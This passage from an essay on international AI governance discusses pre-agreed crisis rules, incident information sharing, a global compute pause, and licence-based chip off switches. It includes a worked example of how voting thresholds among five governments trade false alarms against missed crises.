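Governments could agree in advance on what each of them may do in an AI crisis. As with trade escape clauses, agreement should be easier to reach before anyone knows whose company will cause the trouble. It would depend on each government enforcing the rules against its own companies, even when a rival stands to gain. Purely voluntary cooperation has limits. When security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, one participant recalled that the group "couldn't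 force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Governments also need the same facts. Perez cites a 2026 proposal from The Future Society, a policy organisation, for sharing information about AI incidents across borders. The proposal would give the bodies that have to act a legal right to the data, but it relies on companies noticing their incidents and reporting them honestly.

A pause on computing power would forbid training runs above a certain size until governments agreed to resume. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, but a national law can't stop work outside its jurisdiction. An international pause would have to include nearly everyone with enough chips for a dangerous training run. If such a run needed 5% of the world's AI computing power for three months, a single country outside the agreement with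 10% could finish it in six weeks. Enforcers would have to find large data centres and work out what they were doing.

Other researchers propose building an off switch into the chips. In the designs that Perez describes, a chip stops working by default unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its licence. A thirty-day licence might let a dangerous system run for another month after the regulator decided not to renew it, but with a one-day licence, a fault at the licensing office could shut down every chip by the next morning. The plan also works only if nobody can remove the lock or steal the keys, and it does nothing about chips already in use without the lock.

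Countries would also have to agree on who can stop the chips. Suppose five governments share the decision and judge independently. Each wrongly refuses renewal 2% of the time and recognises a real crisis 80% of the time. If any one of them can stop the chips, false alarms occur in almost 10% of renewals. If all five must agree, they stop the chips in only about a third of real crises. Requiring three of the five would catch 94% of crises with hardly any false alarms. But the governments would be looking at much the same evidence, so their judgements would not be fully independent, and a government whose own company was in the lead would have a strong reason to vote for renewal.
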